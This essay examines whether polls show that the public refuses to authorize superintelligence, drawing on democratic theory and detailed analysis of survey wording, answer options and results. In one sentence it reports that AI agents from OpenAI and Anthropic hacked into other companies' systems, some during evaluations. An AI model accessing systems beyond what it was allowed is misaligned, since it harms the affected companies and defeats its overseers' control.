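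Optimists about AI reject premise 1, and polls cannot settle that dispute. In a Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, but most of them had no way to check that belief. The developers' own statements are better evidence that the risk is serious. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a leaked prospectus for its stock market listing. Companies routinely list remote dangers in such documents, so the warning shows that Anthropic acknowledges the risk, but not how large it is. Truthdig attributes to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, an estimate of a 25% chance that the technology might kill everyone. An optimist who finds that far too high could still accept that someone other than the developer should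 judge the risk.

Lazar and Pascal think that even a perfectly controllable AGI would threaten democracy, because people would hand it more and more of the work of governing until it was also setting their priorities. Their argument does not depend on the danger of extinction.

### Whether such a risk needs permission

Premise 2 conflicts with the ordinary presumption in free societies that people may do whatever the law does not forbid. Nobody held a vote before companies sold the first cars, and few people think that made the car industry illegitimate. No American law forbids building superintelligence. Under this presumption, developers don't need permission, and anyone who wants to stop them has to persuade a legislature to pass a law.

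The presumption protects minorities. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where residents vote on every new building. The Muslim residents would probably lose a vote on building a mosque. He argues similarly that if a quarter of people like an AI product, half hate it and the rest are indifferent, the half who hate it are not entitled to abolish it. He objects to critics who claim that nobody is asking for AI, and points out that about a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily.

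Masley makes an exception for dangers on the scale that campaigners fear. He worries about risks, including existential ones, that "citizens never signed up for", and he thinks people should have democratic control over whether their neighbors can get nuclear weapons. A mosque does not endanger its neighbors' lives, even if it offends some of them. Truthdig gives the example of a fertilizer company in Toronto whose chief executive announces that a new compound might spontaneously detonate and kill everyone in North America. The lack of a statute mentioning the compound would be a poor defense for the company.

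Traffic endangers people too, but voters who think its rules are too lax can elect people who will tighten them. An irreversible harm such as extinction would take away that remedy, because no one would be left to change the rules. Premise 2 is most plausible for risks that are both grave and irreversible, and much less plausible for the ordinary harms of chatbots.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed incidents in which their AI agents hacked into other companies' systems, some of them during the developers' own evaluations. Such incidents make it harder for developers to argue that research endangers nobody until they release a product.

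So the presumption of liberty does not defeat premise 2, but it limits what the premise can establish. Companies that pursue superintelligence today act lawfully. Someone who accepts premise 2 thinks the law ought to require permission, and that a lawful project can still be illegitimate without it.

### Whether elected governments have already decided

Premise 3 conflicts with the common view that a decision is democratically legitimate if the right body made it by the right procedure, whatever the polls show. The British Parliament suspended the death penalty for murder in 1965, when most people supported capital punishment, and hardly anyone thinks the abolition was illegitimate. If elected politicians may act against a majority, they may presumably also decline to act when a majority wants them to. A defender of the companies can therefore say that the American government considered the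 matter and decided against a ban.

President Trump won all seven swing states and the popular vote in 2024 (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). On 29 September 2026, after months of public warnings, he vowed not to "stifle" AI. The same day, he and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside evaluator and a board committee that receives the reports. Hindustan Times notes that the accord is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", and Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* reports that he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

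Voters can hold a president responsible for choosing self-policing over a slowdown, but it is harder to read that choice as authorization to build superintelligence. The accord's terms concern how companies should check their models. They assume that development will continue, but Congress did not vote on them, and they do not give permission to build a system that outperforms all humans. Even the accord's title is misleading, because on the same day Trump ordered the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, which extends the term to systems as limited as a mail sorter. Since people consent to an act only under some description, anyone who treats the accord as permission would have to explain what act it describes.

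The signatories also treated the matter as unsettled. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", and the document refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks was more satisfied, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Congress has not decided either, since the Sanders-Casar bill has not left committee. When a legislature debates a ban and votes it down, it makes a decision that its members can defend and voters can punish. But a bill can sit in committee because a chairman dislikes it, because other business comes first, or because nobody expects it to pass. This difference should matter to anyone who believes strongly in procedures, since a law gets its legitimacy from a vote.

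The defender can say that control of the agenda is part of the procedure. Voters choose representatives knowing that they will take up some matters and neglect others, and a Congress that neglects superintelligence has judged that other things matter more. This fairly describes how legislatures work, but it would also make every omission count as an authorization, even on subjects no member has ever thought about.

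The Democratic victory of 3 November 2026 further complicates the defender's case. The party won at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and, by an Associated Press estimate that Mesa cites, about 255 of the 435 House seats. Financial Express' *US Midterms 2026* (2026) expects divided government from January, with a Republican president facing a Democratic Congress. If an elected government's stance counts as the public's permission, it is unclear whether the public has given permission when the two elected branches disagree. Suppose Congress passed a ban and Trump vetoed it. An override would take two-thirds of each house, so even if every Democrat voted for it, they would need about a dozen Republican senators and 35 Republican representatives. If the override failed, there would lawfully be no ban, but it would be odd to say the public had authorized superintelligence when majorities in both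 chambers had voted to forbid it.

Campaigners cannot claim the election as a refusal either. Financial Express attributes the result to living costs, tariffs and the war with Iran, and International Business Times Australia's *Democrats Flip House and Senate in 2026 Midterms* (2026) reports from exit polls that the cost of living was among the issues voters cited most often. However, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to AI data centers helped shape key races, and that political committees favoring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. But opposing a nearby data center is not the same as having a view on superintelligence, and few voters rank AI among their main concerns.

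Election results have always been hard to read as evidence of what the public wants. Althaus's *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* gives the example of the 1992 presidential election, which Bill Clinton won with 43% of the vote on a turnout of 55%. Of the adults he went on to govern, 76% had either voted against him or not voted. The result still gave him binding, legitimate authority as president, but it did not show what most Americans wanted him to do about any particular subject.

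### What representatives owe to public opinion

Elections give politicians the right to decide, and several theories of democracy add a duty to pay attention to what people want between elections. *Polyarchy* (1971), by the political scientist Robert Dahl, treats a government's continuing responsiveness to the preferences of its citizens, considered as political equals, as a key characteristic of democracy. His *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) adds that citizens should have the final say over which matters come up for decision. Congress's silence on superintelligence fits poorly with Dahl's account if most citizens want the matter settled.

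Hanna Pitkin argued in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that representatives must act in the interests of the people they represent and be responsive to them. They may sometimes go against people's wishes, but if they do so persistently, they need a good reason based on those people's interests and ought to be able to explain it. A senator who thinks that a ban on superintelligence would only hand the technology to China has such a reason. Pitkin's theory allows her to vote against the ban, but not to ignore public opinion on it.

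In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), Thomas Christiano proposes that citizens choose the aims of their society, while politicians and experts work out the means. On this division, experts would estimate how likely an AI system is to escape control, but citizens would decide how large a chance of catastrophe to accept in return for new medicines, because that is a question about aims and engineers have no special standing to answer it. Christiano holds that democratic decisions have authority because they treat citizens publicly as equals, and he finds that authority in votes and elected assemblies. He does not say that polls should settle questions about aims.

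In *Who Gets Represented?*, Enns and Wlezien describe the common theory in political science that, if every voice counted equally, politicians would adopt the position of the median voter, who has as many people on one side of her as on the other. They stress that even then many citizens would not get what they want. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, the median respondent is among the 34% who wanted a conditional prohibition, even if all of the 16% who gave ambiguous answers privately wanted a permanent ban. The permanent ban in the Sanders-Casar bill is stricter than the median position, and current American policy is more permissive.

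On these theories, premise 3 is too strong. A legislature can authorize something over the objections of a majority, as Parliament did in 1965, so an objecting majority does not show that authorization is lacking. But where no legislature has voted, defenders of current policy infer from an elected government's inaction that the public accepts what is happening. That inference fails if most people object in polls. A more defensible version of premise 3 would be that inaction by elected officials does not amount to authorization when a stable, informed majority objects.

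### Whether a poll is the public's voice

Even the repaired premise requires that polls reveal something that could be called the public's view. George Gallup, who founded the Gallup polling organization, was sure they do. In *The Pulse of Democracy* (1940), he and Saul Rae presented polls as a way for ordinary people to be heard between elections and a remedy for the influence of organized interests. He called the survey a "sampling referendum", but Verba (1996) points out in *The Citizen as Respondent* that even Gallup did not think of it as a way to make laws.

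The political scientist Sidney Verba gave the best-known modern defense of polls, based on how unequal other forms of participation are. People with money, time and education write more letters to Congress and write them better. He gives the example of political scientists, who in 1995 rescued federal funding for the social sciences from a congressman's amendment. One of the congressman's staff remarked that they "sure know how to write letters". A survey of randomly chosen people takes them only a few minutes to answer, and it includes people who would never have written. Verba thinks surveys resemble elections with better turnout and richer information.

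Verba's argument fits AI policy well. Six executives signed an accord with the president in person, and their companies can pay for lobbyists. The 2,000 people in the Future of Life Institute's poll had no such access. Verba cites polls on gun control as a useful counterweight. They did not overcome the National Rifle Association, but they showed legislators that the public, and even gun owners, disagreed with it.

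Verba also thinks it matters why people are politically inactive. If they lack money or skills, a survey restores a voice they ought to have had. If they do not care much, he thinks it reasonable for politicians to give more weight to those who do. In his data, abortion accounted for 58% of the political activity of people with the strongest anti-abortion views and 11% of the activity of people on the other side. He did not find it improper that the more committed group got extra attention. A poll that counts all opinions on superintelligence equally is therefore a useful measurement, but Verba gives no reason to treat its result as decisive.

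The sociologist Herbert Blumer argued in "Public Opinion and Public Opinion Polling" (1948) that pollsters wrongly treat society as a collection of separate individuals whose views all weigh the same. He thought real public opinion forms as groups such as unions, companies and churches argue with each other, and that officials respond to it according to the power and conviction behind it. On Blumer's account, a politician learns more about public opinion on superintelligence from the coalition behind the Statement on Superintelligence, which runs from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, than from the 64% figure. Althaus quotes Benjamin Ginsberg's related warning that polls weaken public opinion by drawing attention away from the threat that organized citizens will act.

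In a 1972 lecture, Pierre Bourdieu argued that every opinion poll makes three false assumptions. The first two, in the Spanish text *La opinion publica no existe* (Bourdieu, 1992), are that everyone is able to have an opinion and that all opinions are worth the same. The third, in the English version, is that there is "an agreement about which questions are worth asking", which pollsters assume when they ask everyone the same question. He thought these assumptions distort results even when the sampling is flawless.

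The third assumption is the most damaging to premise 4. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, believed its 2025 poll was the first large public survey in the United States on attitudes to developing AGI and superintelligence. The institute, not the public, decided that the question was worth asking. Verba concedes much of this. He observes that the pollster sets the agenda, that answers depend on the questions, and that wealthy interests can commission the surveys they want because surveys cost money.

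Bourdieu's objection is strong against presenting the 64% as a demand that arose from the public, but weaker against treating it as evidence. Legislators also vote on questions that someone else wrote, and their votes still show where they stand on them. People who had never thought about superintelligence can still react to the idea, and a poll records that reaction. Judging whether the reaction is stable and informed enough for premise 3 requires evidence about the respondents, which Bourdieu's theory cannot supply.

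Althaus distinguishes the binding collective decisions that elections produce from the collective preferences that polls produce, and he writes that there is "still no clear standing within democratic theory" for the people's voice apart from their vote. One can accept both Verba's view that polls are the fairest available record of preferences and Blumer's view that they are a poor record of political force, but neither view makes a poll result a collective decision.

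### Whose majority counts

Premise 1 concerns everyone, but the polls on superintelligence come from the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. If people must authorize the risks they bear, the relevant public may be much larger than any country's electorate.

Democratic theorists' all-affected principle gives a say in a decision to everyone whose interests the decision affects, whether or not they are citizens of the state that makes it. The principle is the modern version of a maxim in Roman private law, "what touches all must be approved by all", which *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice* (Warren, 2017) traces to the Justinian Code.

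The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that letting everyone affected by a decision vote on it would give "virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". A reader's summary of Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2021) sets out the reasoning. If only people whom a decision actually affects may vote on it, nobody can draw up the list of voters until the vote is over, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide. The list therefore has to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, and almost any decision might affect almost anyone. Goodin accepts that this is impractical and proposes international law as a substitute, under which people could claim compensation for the effects of decisions made elsewhere.

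For most subjects this result looks absurd, since a worldwide vote on a town's parking rules would serve no purpose. Superintelligence is the unusual case in which the principle matches common sense, because extinction would affect everyone on any reading. Goodin's substitute, compensation, would fail because nobody would be left to receive it. It could work only for lesser harms, such as job losses abroad.

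Narrower principles also include everyone in the world in this case. Warren restricts the principle to a person's essential interests in governing and developing her own life, and everyone has an essential interest in staying alive. Warren also makes each person's claim to inclusion proportional to her stake in the decision, which complicates matters because stakes differ. A patient with an incurable disease may gain more than a healthy person from a superintelligence that finds cures, and so may accept more risk. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* contrasts this proportional rule with one that gives everyone affected an equal chance to take part. People not yet born raise a further problem, because their existence depends on the decision and pollsters can't interview them.

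The main rival to the all-affected principle, the all-subjected principle, gives a vote only to people who are subject to the laws in question. It would leave the decision on superintelligence to Americans, since American law governs American companies. Warren objects that it ignores harms that cross borders, which could be severe in this case. If Congress permits development, a farmer in Kenya may die as a result, even though the law requires nothing of him. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) conclude in *Enfranchising all subjected* that the principle is best treated as part of the all-affected principle, which has to supplement it anyway.

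An American majority therefore cannot refuse or permit superintelligence on behalf of humanity, and an American president cannot permit it either. The lack of authority to permit it is the bigger problem for developers, because premise 2 requires them to have permission. In Politico's poll, support for a pause was close to half in five other countries and higher than support for continuing, which is little evidence that people outside the United States have given permission.

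The all-affected principle does little to settle who should decide now. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's expansive reading is the only coherent one, and that under this reading the principle can no longer draw boundaries between democratic units, which was its original purpose. No institution exists through which the whole world could vote. Warren suggests that when a decision has wide effects and no responsible body exists, governments should create one, and he cites the Paris climate accord as a step of this kind. The nearest equivalent for superintelligence would be a treaty among states whose legislatures had approved it. Until such a treaty exists, only national governments can decide, and they can reduce the unfairness to foreigners by counting their lives when they do.

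### From refusal to a duty to decide

A weaker conclusion is easier to defend against the objections. When developers impose a risk that they describe as possibly catastrophic, and surveys repeatedly find that most people do not want it imposed yet, elected governments ought to make a binding decision about it, though not necessarily the one the majority wants. In Britain, a petition that collects 100,000 signatures is considered for debate in Parliament, but it changes no law. Polls on superintelligence should have at least a comparable effect, and Pitkin's theory also supports the view that politicians who go against them should explain why.

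Politicians ignore polls on many subjects, so campaigners must explain why superintelligence is different. They can point to the irreversible danger. A government that neglects public opinion on pensions can correct the mistake later, but one that delays on superintelligence may not be able to.

If polls could force a vote, wealthy groups could also buy a place on the agenda by commissioning them, which is Verba's worry about who pays. A reasonable safeguard would be to require similar results from pollsters with different sponsors. Polls on the pace of AI meet that standard, because Pew and AP-NORC agree, but polls on superintelligence itself do not yet, given who sponsored them. The Future of Life Institute has encouraged independent researchers to run more surveys.

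To decide the question, legislators would need a proposal that specifies which systems the law covers, whether it stops research or only release, and what evidence would lift a conditional prohibition. The Sanders-Casar bill answers most of these questions, but its ban is permanent, so members of Congress who hold the median view in the Future of Life Institute's poll would need a chance to vote for an amendment that adds a safety test. Because the United States has no national referendum, Congress would decide, with a recorded vote in each chamber to show citizens whom to hold responsible.

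The companies cannot run this process themselves. Some have invited the public to comment on how their models should behave. Lazar and Pascal welcome this but distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control, since a company that accepts inputs still decides where to allow them. The committee of about ten members that Trump has said he may create to oversee AI would have a similar weakness if he chose its members and it considered only how to build AI safely. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers a framework of "Democracy Levels" for judging how far decisions about AI have moved toward public control. For superintelligence, the essential test is whether the public's representatives can refuse and make the companies stop.

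The public must also be able to consent or refuse in time. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 49% of respondents expected superhuman AI within five years. They may be wrong, but if Congress waits until a company announces that it has built such a system, Congress will be too late to decide whether to authorize its development. A temporary pause would keep the choice open, but it would also give campaigners for a ban part of what they want before any vote on it, and supporters of development would reasonably insist on a deadline.

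Both sides would have to accept the result of a legislative vote. If Congress voted, after open debate, to allow superintelligence under stated safety conditions, the vote would count as authorization, at least on behalf of Americans. A poll the following week in which 64% still objected would be a reason to campaign for repeal, but it would not cancel the vote.

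## How question wording and answer options change the majority

Poll respondents have to choose among the answers the pollster wrote, so someone who dislikes both a permanent ban and the present rules can't propose an alternative. The same people can form different majorities when offered different answers. The argument from polls depends on a majority that objects to superintelligence, so critics ask how much of that majority comes from the questionnaire. *What does the public think about AI*, an overview of opinion research, warns that survey results are "heavily dependent on question framing, sampling methods, and timing".

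### What experiments on wording have found

Researchers measure wording effects with split-sample experiments, in which they give randomly assigned groups different versions of a question and compare the answers. Because the groups are random, a gap larger than sampling error can be attributed to the wording.

Donald Rugg published the classic example of a question-wording effect in 1941. When interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, 62% said no. When they asked a comparable group whether the United States should forbid such speeches, only 46% said yes. Not allowing a speech means forbidding it, but the choice of word seems to have shifted the result by 16 percentage points. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s and discussed it in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). Americans had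 become more tolerant of such speeches, but the gap remained. Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz suggested in 1986 that people without strong views say no to both questions, because "allow" sounds like support and "forbid" sounds like active opposition.

Campaigners who say that the public has never given companies permission to build superintelligence need to know how many people would allow it, while those who want a ban need to know how many would forbid it. On Rugg's pattern, fewer people would say that it should be forbidden than would say that it should not be allowed.

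Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, can turn a minority into a majority. Schuman and Presser gave one group the statement that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60% agreed. They gave another group the reverse statement, and 57% agreed. When a third group had to choose between the two, 46% blamed individuals, about 14 points fewer than had agreed with the first statement.

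Leaving out a middle option can also change the size of the majority. Schuman and Presser found that offering a middle position usually raises the share who choose it by 10 to 20 points, mostly without changing the balance between the two sides. Two polls from 2023 fit this pattern. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49% of Americans said AI development was too fast, while 30% chose the middle option, that the pace was fine. In an AI Policy Institute poll that asked whether to slow AI down or speed it up, 72% preferred slowing down. The samples also differed, so the middle option may not explain the whole gap. By September 2026, a majority said AI was developing too fast even when offered a middle option. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 64% of AP-NORC's respondents gave this answer, while 27% said the pace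 was about right.

A double-barrelled question combines two claims but allows only one answer. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters whether they agreed that there is "a serious risk" of losing control of powerful AI and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed, and 84% agreed. Someone who thinks the risk is small but still wants Congress to guard against it has no accurate answer to give, and the 84% figure doesn't show how many respondents think the risk is serious.

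### Three pairings in one survey

The same June 2026 survey shows most clearly how the alternatives on offer can make or break a majority for a ban. The institute interviewed 1,007 likely voters and asked them three times which of two approaches to AI regulation they preferred. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which prints the full questionnaire, describes the approaches as follows:

- **No regulation.** AI systems face no requirements of their own. Users bear all responsibility for illegal activity, and the companies that produce the models face no additional rules.
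- **Regulatory guardrails.** The law requires companies to build safety measures and security standards into their most advanced models. These must address extreme risks, which include helping to create bioweapons and evading human control.
- **Ban.** Building AI systems more powerful than those that exist now becomes illegal "for the time being". Companies may build them only after more research has proved that they would be safe.

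| Choice offered | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% guardrails, 8% no regulation | 14% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation | 19% |
| Guardrails or ban | 66% guardrails, 21% ban | 13% |

Voters prefer guardrails, or mandatory safety standards, to either a ban or no regulation. Support for making more powerful AI illegal is 63% when the alternative is no regulation (second row) but 21% when the alternative is guardrails (third row), so advocates and opponents of a ban could each support their case by quoting only one row.

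We can estimate who makes up the 63% by assuming that nobody ranks guardrails, the middle option, last. The 21% who chose the ban over guardrails are then the people whose first choice is a ban. The other 42 points come from people who prefer guardrails to a ban, and a ban to nothing. On this estimate, two-thirds of the voters who support a ban would choose guardrails instead if they could.

What these voters refuse is powerful AI without rules. The institute draws the same conclusion, writing that support for the ban reads like "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". (It uses "refusal" loosely, for a preference between policies.)

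Campaigners for a ban have one good reply, which is that none of the three options mentioned superintelligence. The ban on offer would stop every system more powerful than today's, including a slightly better chatbot. A voter could reject that as excessive and still want to forbid a system that outperforms all humans.

Second, the guardrails option is very attractive as described. It requires companies to prevent AI from evading human control, without suggesting that this might be difficult. If nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent system, strict enforcement would forbid companies to build one, and the 66% may have chosen something close to a conditional prohibition without noticing it. If the requirement turned out to be unenforceable, the relevant result would be the second row of the table, where voters preferred the ban by more than three to one.

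Critics can answer that Congress has not yet tried mandatory standards. Voters would have to choose between a ban and no regulation only if standards failed or Congress never passed any. Until then, they can still support standards, which they prefer to both.

In these three pairings, respondents read only a description of each approach, with no mention of costs, of China or of lost medical advances. Many other questions in the survey included what supporters and critics say, so the institute's claim to have presented regulation "with the counterargument attached" is true of those questions but not of the pairings. The survey therefore provides good evidence about which of the three policies people like best, but weaker evidence that they would still like it after hearing the case against it.

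The institute repeated the exercise with local AI data centers. Voters preferred banning new ones in their community to allowing them without AI rules, by 57% to 21%. When the alternative was data centers whose AI systems had to meet safety standards, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the regulated data centers. Democrats split evenly, 44% to 44%. The data center ban kept two-thirds of its support, whereas the ban on more powerful AI kept only one-third. Many people apparently object to data centers for reasons that AI safety rules would not address, such as noise or electricity use.

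### Why 82% and 21% can come from the same voters

Earlier in the same questionnaire, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI systems smarter than humans until they can show that they can control them, and 8% disagreed. Only 21% of the same sample chose a temporary ban over guardrails, even though the earlier statement seems to describe a conditional prohibition of superintelligence.

The two questions differ in at least four ways. The 82% agreed with a single statement, while the 21% chose between two policies. The statement concerned AI smarter than humans, while the ban covered anything more powerful than today's systems. The statement said what companies should do, but the ban would make building such systems illegal, which many people find harsher, as Rugg's respondents did. The statement also presented no alternative and named no cost, so disagreeing with it meant saying that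 companies should build machines they cannot control.

The institute asked everyone both questions and did not vary one feature at a time, so the results can't show how many points each difference accounts for. The rest of the survey suggests that some of the gap comes from the agree-or-disagree format. All three statements in that format received at least 82% support. No policy in any other format reached 80%, and support ranged from 55% to 71% when respondents first read supporters' and opponents' arguments. If acquiescence added about 14 points, as it did in Schuman and Presser's crime experiment, the true figure would still be close to 70%.

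A voter can also hold both views without contradiction. She may think that nobody should build a smarter-than-human system they cannot control, and that a law requiring companies to keep control of their models is the way to prevent this. Together, the two results describe someone who wants development to continue under enforceable conditions and to stop if those conditions fail.

Support for federal oversight ran from 59% to 78% across eight questions about different policies, such as national-security testing, a formal review process and company-led standards. The institute calls these questions "framings" and also presents the range as evidence that wording hardly matters. But the toplines give no sign that random groups saw different versions, so the range shows that most voters like several kinds of oversight, not how their answers would change if a pollster described one policy in different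 words.

### How the Future of Life Institute's 64% and 95% arise

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reached its 64% figure by adding the 30% who answered "never" to the 34% who set a safety condition. Adding that 34% instead to the 16% who accepted normal business development or top speed gives 50% who would allow superhuman AI in some circumstances, compared with 30% who would not allow it in any. A headline reporting that half of Americans are open to superhuman AI would therefore be as accurate as FLI's.

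Respondents answered differently about expert-level and superhuman AI, which is evidence that they were reading the descriptions. The Future of Life Institute reports that 17% wanted nobody ever to develop expert-level AI and 40% wanted a halt until it was proven controllable and safe. For superhuman AI, the figures were 30% and 34%. If people had just picked the most cautious-sounding answer, the results for the two technologies would have been similar.

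The questionnaire was also less one-sided than FLI's campaigning might suggest. Respondents rated six benefits and six risks of superhuman AI. 67% thought that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop it, and 66% thought that potential human extinction was a good reason not to.

Max Tegmark's 95% is a much weaker figure because it includes everyone except the 5% who chose the most extreme answer available. By the same method, someone could claim that 70% of Americans do not want a permanent ban on superhuman AI, because only 30% chose "never".

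Another question in the same survey gives a different impression. Respondents rated several approaches to developing advanced AI one at a time, including unrestricted development. Bryson Gillette lists the groups most likely to support it: 52% of people who work in AI and machine learning, 46% of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, and 39% each of technology workers, daily AI users and people who scored low on a test of what AI can already do. The low scorers are 15% of adults, so their support alone would amount to about 6% of all adults, more than the 5% on which Tegmark's figure depends.

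Those ratings have a problem of their own. Heavily regulated development was the most popular approach among the AI workers, so at least 52% of them must have supported it, and the same share supported unrestricted development. Some of them must have supported both. People who rate policies one by one can approve of policies that exclude each other, which is a reason to discount the 39% and the 52%. It is equally a reason to discount the 64% of all adults who supported an "immediate pause" in the same list of approaches. (That 64% is a different result from the 64% who answered "not yet" or "never", although FLI gives both in the same summary.)

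### Why a pause gets 68% in one poll and 48% in another

In September 2026, Data for Progress found that 68% of likely voters supported a pause. Less than two weeks later, a Public First poll for Politico found 48% support among all adults.

Differences between the questions explain much of the gap. Data for Progress described a proposal and asked whether people supported it, while Public First offered two views and asked which people preferred. According to Common Dreams, the proposed pause would last until guardrails were in place, so a respondent could support it and still expect AI to advance. The 68% also covers the proposal's ban on superintelligence. The pause in Politico's poll was more demanding. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian summary, the view in favor of it was that AI is already advanced enough and further improvement needs to be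 paused. The opposing view was that work on more powerful models should continue because they would bring humanity significant benefits.

A third poll from the same month used a milder verb, "slow." The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that Reuters and the polling company Ipsos asked 1,277 adults whether slowing AI development would be good or bad. Of these, 55% said good, 13% said bad, and about a third were unsure or did not answer.

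Much of the variation comes from people who took neither side, and the last column of this table leaves them out.

| Pollster, September 2026 | What respondents judged | For | Against | "For" among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | A pause combined with a ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% | 73% |
| Public First | A pause, or continuing for the benefits | 48% | 31% | 61% |
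| Reuters/Ipsos | Whether a slowdown is good or bad | 55% | 13% | 81% |

In all three polls, more people want AI to slow down or pause than oppose this. The size of the lead depends on how drastic the measure is and whether the alternative has a stated benefit. Supporters make up more than half of all respondents in two of the polls and just under half in the other.

### The wording tests of 2023

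Only a split-sample experiment can separate these causes, and YouGov ran one in April 2023. More than 1,000 technology leaders had just signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. YouGov had already asked Americans about the letter, quoting its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 69% of respondents supported a pause while 13% opposed it. People complained that the question gave only the signatories' side, so YouGov randomly assigned each of 1,000 new respondents to one of three wordings.

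One group read a plain question about a six-month pause, with no arguments, and supported the pause by 57% to 22%. (Some accounts, including one by the research organization Rethink Priorities, give 58%.) The second group saw the original question and supported the pause by 61% to 19%. The third also read that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened enormously beneficial research, and supported the pause by 60% to 20%. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, "at least for the wording tested".

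Each group contained only about 330 people, so the margin of error is more than 5 points for each percentage and nearly 8 for a difference between two groups. The test could have detected an effect as large as Rugg's but not one of 4 or 5 points. The most striking difference is between the two polls with identical wording. Support for the pause was 8 points lower in the second, which YouGov conducted slightly longer after the letter's release and with different questions beforehand. Timing and context may have mattered more than the arguments in the question.

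Rethink Priorities (2023) changed the question further in the same month. Its questionnaire mentioned "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000, added the contrary view of other technology leaders, and let respondents say they were neutral. Support for a pause fell from a comfortable majority to 51%, with 25% opposed and 20% neutral, but supporters still outnumbered opponents two to one.

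Monmouth University found that only 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% did. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and offered fewer answer options. The samples also differed, but public opinion rarely shifts by 39 points in three months, so the differences in wording and answer options probably explain part of the gap.

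Poll results on whether AI will cause human extinction vary widely with the wording of the question. When YouGov asked how likely AI was to end the human race, without a time limit, 44% thought it at least somewhat likely. When Rethink Priorities asked about the next 50 years, 22% thought it at least moderately likely, and 9% thought so for the next 10 years. When Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the single most likely cause of extinction, 4% picked AI and 42% picked nuclear war.

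Naming a danger also makes people more worried about it. YouGov first asked respondents how concerned they were about the end of the human race, without mentioning a cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later, 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing it, and 66% about nuclear weapons causing it. Nobody should be more worried about extinction from one cause than about extinction from any cause. YouGov identified this as the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of treating a specific event as more likely than a general one that includes it. Surveys that describe how a superintelligence might escape control probably raise concern in the same way.

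### Questions that attach a price

People can easily say they favor caution when a poll question mentions no downside, so questions that include one are more informative. The downside is usually falling behind China.

In September 2023, a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute tested five versions of the argument that it is better for America than for China to lead in AI. According to Vox, the majority rejected it each time. In one version, 67% wanted to restrict how powerful AI models can become even though American companies might fall behind China, and 14% disagreed. Three years later, Reuters and Ipsos asked which was more important for the United States, and 73% chose ensuring that AI development is safe and responsible, while 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world.

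Those pollsters told respondents that safety and speed conflict. When people rate the two aims separately, many want both. In AP-NORC's poll, about eight in ten called it highly important that the government keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. CBS News links the small share of its respondents who wanted to stop AI altogether to the wish to stay ahead of China and the hope of medical breakthroughs. Forced choices are better evidence of what people would sacrifice than separate ratings, which better show their wish to avoid any sacrifice.

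Results also depend on how a question describes the downside of each option. Public Citizen cites a poll in which 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "taking a careful, controlled approach" to moving "as fast as possible" toward extremely powerful AI. The careful option also promised to keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. A respondent worried about national security could therefore choose caution without giving up anything, so the 75% is weak evidence of how people would trade safety against American leadership.

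Support for caution shrinks when it requires relying on other countries. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 55% favored working with other countries on shared safety standards after reading that such agreements could slow America down while China continued without restrictions. Republicans supported this by only 49% to 33%. In May, Fox News (2026) found voters almost evenly divided, 51% to 49%, over whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently. A worldwide prohibition of superintelligence would depend on such coordination, so these results weaken the case campaigners make when they count everyone worried about AI as a supporter of a global ban. In Politico's poll, Trump's voters were split on the pause itself, with 44% in favor and 40% for continuing, and nearly half thought the United States must not fall behind in AI even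 if keeping its lead meant taking risks.

Another drawback of restricting AI is slower innovation. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults in summer 2025 and found them receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Bipartisan majorities still favored all five proposals they considered for regulating AI domestically. But people who accept some lost innovation in return for regulation may not be willing to give up everything a superintelligence might invent.

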